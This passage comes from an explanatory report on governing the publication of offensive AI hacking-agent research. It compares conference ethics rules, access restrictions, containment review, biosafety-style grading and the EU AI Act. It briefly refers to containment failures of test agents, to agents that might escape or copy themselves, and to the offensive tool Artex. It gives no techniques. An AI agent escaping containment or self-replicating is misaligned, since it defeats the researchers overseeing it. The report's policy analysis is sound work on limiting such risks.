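The July paper by Happe and colleagues is stricter. It proposes that conferences require a structured assessment of every dual-use paper. The assessment would cover whether the work helps defenders more than attackers, what safeguards it has, whether the authors could reverse the release and how easily somebody could use the agent. Happe and colleagues also recommend that authors analyse how others might modify the harness, and test it with at least two models to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. They would put any attacking component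 behind structured access.

The question about reversing a release is the most useful addition, because the answer for open code is always no. An author who has to write that down may at least think more carefully about when to release. But the recommendation on structured access is awkward for two of the three authors, Happe and Cito, who had released the new Cochise to everyone only two months earlier. The July paper makes their arguments for that release harder to accept.

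Guan and colleagues call for field-wide standards, including independent review of containment and common rules for redaction. Each laboratory now designs its own containment, and the accidents of 2026 suggest that the people who build a test are poor judges of whether it is isolated. An outside reviewer might have asked Irregular to prove that its tests had no internet connection. Such a review would have to happen before the experiment, but conference reviewers see only the finished paper. Hantke and colleagues point to earlier suggestions that could fill this gap, such as registering studies in advance or sharing review boards between institutions.

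A containment review would add little for a typical paper in the audit, since its agent was probably too weak to escape and had no instructions to copy itself. Common redaction rules would affect more papers, because about half released code or prompts. Guan and colleagues redacted details case by case, considering how much each omission would hamper researchers trying to understand the threat. This test is sensible, but careful people can apply it differently. The Illinois group named its model and withheld its prompts, the Toronto group withheld both the model's name and the tools, and Palisade published everything. With a common standard, readers could at least tell whether an omission was normal practice or a way of avoiding scrutiny.

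The most demanding proposal borrows from biology, where institutions specially review experiments that others could misuse to make weapons. Happe and colleagues suggest that committees could judge how far a dangerous ability might spread before anyone publishes it, with stricter handling for worse dangers, like the graded safety levels of biological laboratories. For example, they say researchers should not openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, and should test it only in isolation.

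They also explain that the comparison is imperfect because setting up a biological laboratory costs enough to keep many people out, while running a downloaded model costs very little. A committee that delays one university paper may therefore delay few attackers. Graded review could also miss improvements that are unoriginal but, by their own argument, can be alarming if they make attacks cheaper. Most of the 54 agents would presumably land in the lowest grade and get little scrutiny. So might a convenient tool like Artex, which used old techniques and did more harm than any research prototype is known to have done.

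| Rule or proposal | What a typical paper would have had to add | Would the authors have had to withhold code? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX, 2026 symposium | A page on possible harms, including those that remain | No, sharing it was the default | Authors can write the page and change nothing |
| USENIX, 2027 symposium | A statement on access to code, with the ethics appendix optional | No, but reviewers can see private code | Authors may no longer list the remaining harms |
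| IEEE, 2026 symposium | Reports on ethics-board review and disclosure | No | Most agents exploit no new flaw that could be disclosed |
| Happe and Cito's checklist | At least one concrete precaution | Not if they took another precaution | No minimum strength |
| Guan and colleagues' shared standards | An outside check of containment and agreed redactions | Probably some of it | Review has to come before the experiment |
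| Review modelled on biology | A committee's approval before publication | Only for the most dangerous agents | Attackers face almost no cost of entry |

None of these would bind somebody like Artex's developer, who has no university, conference or journal to answer to, but the law might. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues think that releasing an agent under an open-source licence could count as putting it into service. The agent could then fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, if it met the definition of one. They regard this as uncertain, and a developer outside Europe might not care. Still, the possibility gives a European university group a practical reason to get legal advice before posting the code. A group that gives the agent only to vetted researchers may face less legal risk.
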